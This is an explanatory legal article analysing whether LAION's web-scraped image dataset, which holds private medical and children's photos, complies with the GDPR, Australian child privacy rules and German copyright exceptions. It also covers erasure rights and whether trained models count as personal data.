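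In Australia, sexual deepfakes of children already counted as child abuse material in 2024. On 25 November 2026, Parliament added a Digital Duty of Care, which requires companies to address risks of serious harm from their services. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* says it covers social media, games, apps and AI chatbots. Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) reports that it also strengthens powers against apps that create fake nude images and gives people legal recourse when a company's breach harms them. The duty partly answers the demand for redress, but it deals more with how services affect their users than with how developers collect training data.

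Human Rights Watch had hoped that the Children's Online Privacy Code would ban scraping. A December 2024 law required Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), to write the Code within two years. The Code was still unfinished at the start of December 2026. In *Children's Online Privacy Code*, the OAIC gave 10 December as the deadline for registering the Code.

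The March draft, OAIC's *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026), would apply to online services that children are likely to use or that mainly concern children's activities, such as family photo-sharing apps and school management systems. By default, these services could collect, use or disclose only the data about a child that they strictly need. They would need a parent's consent for children under 15, and could collect data only when doing so is consistent with the child's best interests.

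None of the draft Code's 40 section headings mentions AI or scraping, and the Code would probably not cover LAION's list. But a child, or a parent of a child under 15, could require a covered service to destroy the child's data, usually within 30 days. This would give families a legal way to follow LAION's advice to remove photos at the source, at least when a covered service hosts them.

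## Does publishing only links take LAION outside the GDPR?

The GDPR (General Data Protection Regulation), the EU's main privacy law, applies to anyone who processes personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. LAION responds to image removal requests in its current FAQ by saying that its datasets contain only web addresses and metadata, so "there is nothing to remove". Its lawyers made the same argument in 2023 to the photographer Robert Kneschke, who wanted his stock photos taken out. PetaPixel's *AI Image Dataset Demands Money from Photographer* (2023) quotes their letter: "There are simply no pictures that could be deleted".

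This is a fair argument about the photo itself. Only the host can take a photo offline, and anyone could compile much the same list again from Common Crawl. But although LAION denies holding pictures, it doesn't claim to be outside the GDPR altogether. In the same FAQ, it accepts that an entry can be personal data, and it accepts removal requests from people whose own image appears in an entry's picture or address.

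### Can an address and a caption be personal data?

Jane Roe's entry is almost certainly personal data. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had written on her web page that a named colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. The EU Court of Justice held that putting this online was processing of personal data, and that the injury was health data. A caption about Jane Roe's knee operation is very similar.

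LAION takes a narrower view of names, stating in its FAQ that a name in the alt text is not personal data if the picture doesn't show that person. This is true of a bare "John Smith", which could be anybody, but not when the rest of the caption describes someone identifiable. For example, the caption "Jane Roe, knee scar six weeks after surgery" would reveal her operation even if she weren't in the picture.

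Lapine's entries are harder to classify because they didn't include her name. The Court treats identifiability as relative, so the same information can be personal data for one holder and not for another. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, it held that such a number is personal data for anyone with reasonable means of linking it to the owner, and indirectly for a manufacturer that passes it to such people. LAION makes its links available to everyone, and anyone who opens a working link to Lapine's photos sees her face. A dead link with an anonymous caption may not identify anyone, at least if no archive kept the picture.

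### Was downloading the images processing?

LAION's argument applies to the list it published, but not to how it made the list. The GDPR's definition of processing includes collecting, storing, retrieving and using data, and it sets no minimum duration. LAION acknowledges in its FAQ that it downloaded the pictures to score them, so it processed photos of recognisable people, including those it later rejected.

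The GDPR expressly covers automated processing. LAION could point out that its software only compared pictures with text, briefly and without anyone looking, which matters for how serious the intrusion was. Deleting the pictures helps LAION more against a demand for erasure, since it has no downloaded photo left to erase. But it also published embeddings computed from the pictures, which the FAQ omits when it describes the datasets as lists of addresses and alt texts.

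### Does the Google Spain ruling apply to a dataset?

In *Google Spain* (2014), Mario Costeja González objected that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to recover social security debts. Google argued that it didn't control other people's web pages and didn't distinguish personal data from anything else on them. The Court of Justice held that Google processed personal data by finding, indexing, storing and presenting it. Google was also a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how personal data are processed, because it made those decisions for its search engine. Costeja González could ask Google to remove the links even though the newspaper could lawfully keep the notices online.

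LAION made comparable decisions. It chose the source archive, the similarity threshold and the fields in each row, and website operators had no say in those choices. If the ruling also applies to LAION, it can't just refer people to the host, because the Court did not require them to go to the publisher first.

There are good reasons to distinguish a dataset from a search engine, though. The Court was worried that anyone could search a name and get a structured overview of that person's life, and it ordered removal only from the results of those searches. Most people who download LAION's files want to train a model, not look someone up. But this difference matters more for how much weight a person's interests get than for who is the controller. It was also a weaker argument for LAION in 2022, when LAION ran a public search site for the dataset, than it is now that the site is offline.

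LAION has a better defence in a later ruling, *GC and Others* (2019). The Court held that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines, but only within their powers and capabilities, and in practice only after a person asks for removal. LAION could argue that it too must act on requests but need not screen billions of entries in advance.

However, LAION can't recall a list that people have downloaded, whereas a search engine can remove a result for all its users. This is a reason to expect LAION to check more before publishing. In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court required an online marketplace operator to identify adverts containing sensitive data before publishing them. But a marketplace receives adverts one at a time from its own users, so this comparison is loose too, and neither judgment settles how much LAION should have checked.

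In its December 2023 withdrawal notice, LAION wrote that, following a discussion with the Hamburg data protection authority, it considered that the child sexual abuse data "must be deleted immediately" under Article 17 of the GDPR, which covers erasure. That article applies only to personal data, so the notice is hard to reconcile with the idea that links fall outside the law. The notice is weaker evidence than a ruling, however, and LAION didn't specify whether it meant its own links or the images that users had downloaded. The duty to erase abuse material immediately also doesn't extend to every ordinary photo.

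### What can the Kneschke case settle?

The best-known lawsuit against LAION, brought by Kneschke, concerns copyright. He wants an injunction because LAION copied his photo without permission while building the dataset, although his picture agency's website prohibited access by bots. He does not claim that the photo reveals anything private.

Hamburg's regional court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under a copyright exception that allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to obtain information, for scientific research. The city's higher regional court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 on two grounds, according to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025). It applied the research exception because making the dataset was a methodical step towards later knowledge and no company had a decisive influence over LAION. It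 also applied the general mining exception, which is open to commercial users too. Rights holders can opt out of that exception, but only in machine-readable form, and Kneschke hadn't shown that the agency's notice, written in ordinary language, met this condition in 2021.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the next appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction under copyright law, so the remaining question was whether an exception justified it. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one text isn't data mining, while LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example. Koch said the court would have to refer any open questions about the underlying EU directive to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives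 the decision date as 17 December 2026. A referral would postpone the final judgment, probably by more than a year.

The case is still useful for the privacy question. The published list contains no photos, but the courts examined the downloads separately from it, according to *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of the court's announcement by CEPIC, a picture industry association.

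A copyright exception does not excuse a breach of privacy law. The EU directive behind the text and data mining exceptions requires any processing of personal data to comply with the GDPR. LAION's FAQ cites the research exception as permission for any organisation to publish collections of links for research, but that answers at most a photographer's copyright complaint. A patient in a leaked photo usually doesn't own the copyright and so can't use the opt-out, which is for rights holders. Even if LAION won its copyright case outright in the Federal Court of Justice, Lapine's position would not change.

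### What could justify the list?

The dataset can fall under the GDPR and still be lawful. LAION needs a legal basis, most likely legitimate interests. To rely on it, LAION must have a lawful aim, the processing must be necessary for that aim, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. LAION can argue that the dataset supports open research and that outsiders can inspect the data. In summary proceedings in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne allowed Meta to train AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts on this basis. But Meta had told its users in advance and given them a way to object, while LAION had no such contact with the people in its pictures.

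National regulators disagree about scraping. The Dutch authority warned in 2024 that scraping by private organisations is almost always illegal. In June 2025 the French authority, the CNIL, accepted that legitimate interests can justify it under certain conditions. The CNIL expects developers to define in advance what data they need, delete irrelevant data and respect sites that clearly object to scraping. It also recommends excluding sites that are full of sensitive data, such as health forums. Common Crawl follows robots.txt, which meets part of what the CNIL asks for, but LAION's filters did not screen out medical pages.

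Health data need a further justification, because the GDPR prohibits processing them unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. This fits a patient who posts a photo of her own scar, but not Lapine, who didn't publish hers. Another allows processing for research on the basis of national law, and Germany's Federal Data Protection Act permits such processing without consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh the patient's. LAION could argue that a broad dataset needs medical pictures, but it would have more trouble showing that it needed these particular ones, since it didn't know they were there.

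Publication may be LAION's weakest point. The same section of the German act allows researchers to publish personal data only with consent or when doing so is indispensable for presenting findings about events of contemporary history. LAION published its list for anyone to download. Lawyers could dispute whether the rule covers data that were already online, but *Google Spain* suggests that data protection law still applies to such data.

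Under the GDPR's legitimate interests provision, controllers must take particular account of children's interests. A child in a preschool photo did not choose to publish it and may live with the consequences for decades. This makes it hard to defend including a child's full name beside the name of their preschool, though it doesn't prohibit every picture of a child in a dataset.

LAION has a stronger argument on the duty to inform people. The GDPR normally requires a controller that didn't get personal data directly from the people concerned to inform them within a month. There is an exception where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, particularly for research. Most entries contain no contact details, and collecting them would have meant gathering far more personal data. LAION would still have to protect people in other ways, such as by making the information public.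 Its website provides some of this information, though few of the people affected are likely to visit it.

### Who can ask LAION to remove an entry?

Citizenship doesn't affect whether the GDPR applies, although LAION's FAQ answers a question from "an EU citizen". Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to processing in the context of a controller's establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. The preamble adds that the regulation protects people whatever their nationality or place of residence. LAION's *Privacy Policy* names the Hamburg association as the controller responsible for its website and invites requests about its datasets through the same page.

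Lapine in California and the children in Brazil and Australia therefore have the same rights against LAION as someone in Hamburg. In practice, LAION has acted for people outside the EU. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the reported photos of children were gone from the new release. Stability AI is a British company, so claims against it would fall mainly under the UK's version of the GDPR, which has a similar rule for companies established there.

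In 2022, LAION's conditions would probably have excluded Lapine because her photos had no name attached. Now a recognisable picture is enough, so she would qualify. The change brings LAION closer to the law, because someone can be identifiable without being named.

People make the request through an online form, and LAION isn't allowed to charge for an ordinary request. LAION investigates and removes the entry "if verifiable", but doesn't explain in its FAQ or privacy policy what proof it accepts. Under the GDPR, a controller can ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about the requester's identity. For someone like Lapine, this could mean sending LAION another photo of her face. Some check is sensible, since otherwise anyone could have other people's entries deleted.

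A successful erasure request covers the data LAION still stores and its future releases, but not copies others have already downloaded, which LAION can't delete. However, a controller that has to erase data it made public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request, as LAION's privacy policy acknowledges. LAION can't know everyone who has a copy, but it could publish the hashes or row numbers of removed entries, and it has already shown users how to compare an old copy with Re-LAION-5B. Leaving an entry out of the next release without announcing it would probably not be enough.

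The GDPR also limits the right to erasure for research, but only where deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. LAION would struggle to show that deleting one row among billions would do that. It would have a stronger case if a very large group of people requested deletion at once.

### Is a trained model personal data?

If a model counts as personal data, people could direct requests at the model itself, not only at the list of links or the training images. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not count as personal data, because they store fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them, not information about particular people. On this view, people can demand access or erasure for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. The authority added that training must still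 comply with the GDPR.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a less general position in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to show an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data used in training or obtain it through ordinary prompts. The Board said regulators should judge this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

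The extraction experiments make it hard for early versions of Stable Diffusion to pass this test, but the experiments took so much effort that regulators could reasonably disagree about whether anyone is likely to repeat them. Even if the model failed, Lapine would still have to show that it held information about her.

Courts applying copyright law, not the GDPR, have also disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 the English High Court held, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy of its training pictures because it doesn't store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's language models contained song lyrics that they could reproduce.

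Under the Board's opinion, regulators can respond to unlawful training with measures as severe as ordering the erasure of the dataset or the model. Erasing a whole model over a few photos would probably be disproportionate, so regulators would be more likely to require output filtering or retraining.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would help AI developers. Under the draft, information would not become personal data for one organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. That would weaken the argument based on vehicle numbers, though LAION can open its own links and see the faces. The draft would also confirm legitimate interests as a possible legal basis for developing AI, and would allow some sensitive data to remain if developers try to avoid collecting it and remove what they find. But people would gain an unconditional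 right to object, so Lapine would not have to argue about whether LAION's interests outweigh hers.

### Has any regulator acted against LAION?

No data protection authority is publicly known to have issued a decision or fine against LAION over private photographs, and neither Lapine nor the children's families are publicly known to have filed a formal complaint. The discussion in December 2023 shows that the Hamburg authority knew about the dataset, but LAION's notice mentions no order. Earlier in 2023, the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk had reported that AI training datasets, including LAION's, often contained sensitive and private information about people who didn't know it was there.

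The lack of a decision doesn't mean that the authority approved. Regulators settle many matters informally, and LAION's withdrawal of the list made the matter much less urgent. Anyone affected could still complain to the Hamburg authority free of charge. If it neither handled the complaint nor reported on its progress within three months, they could take the authority to court.
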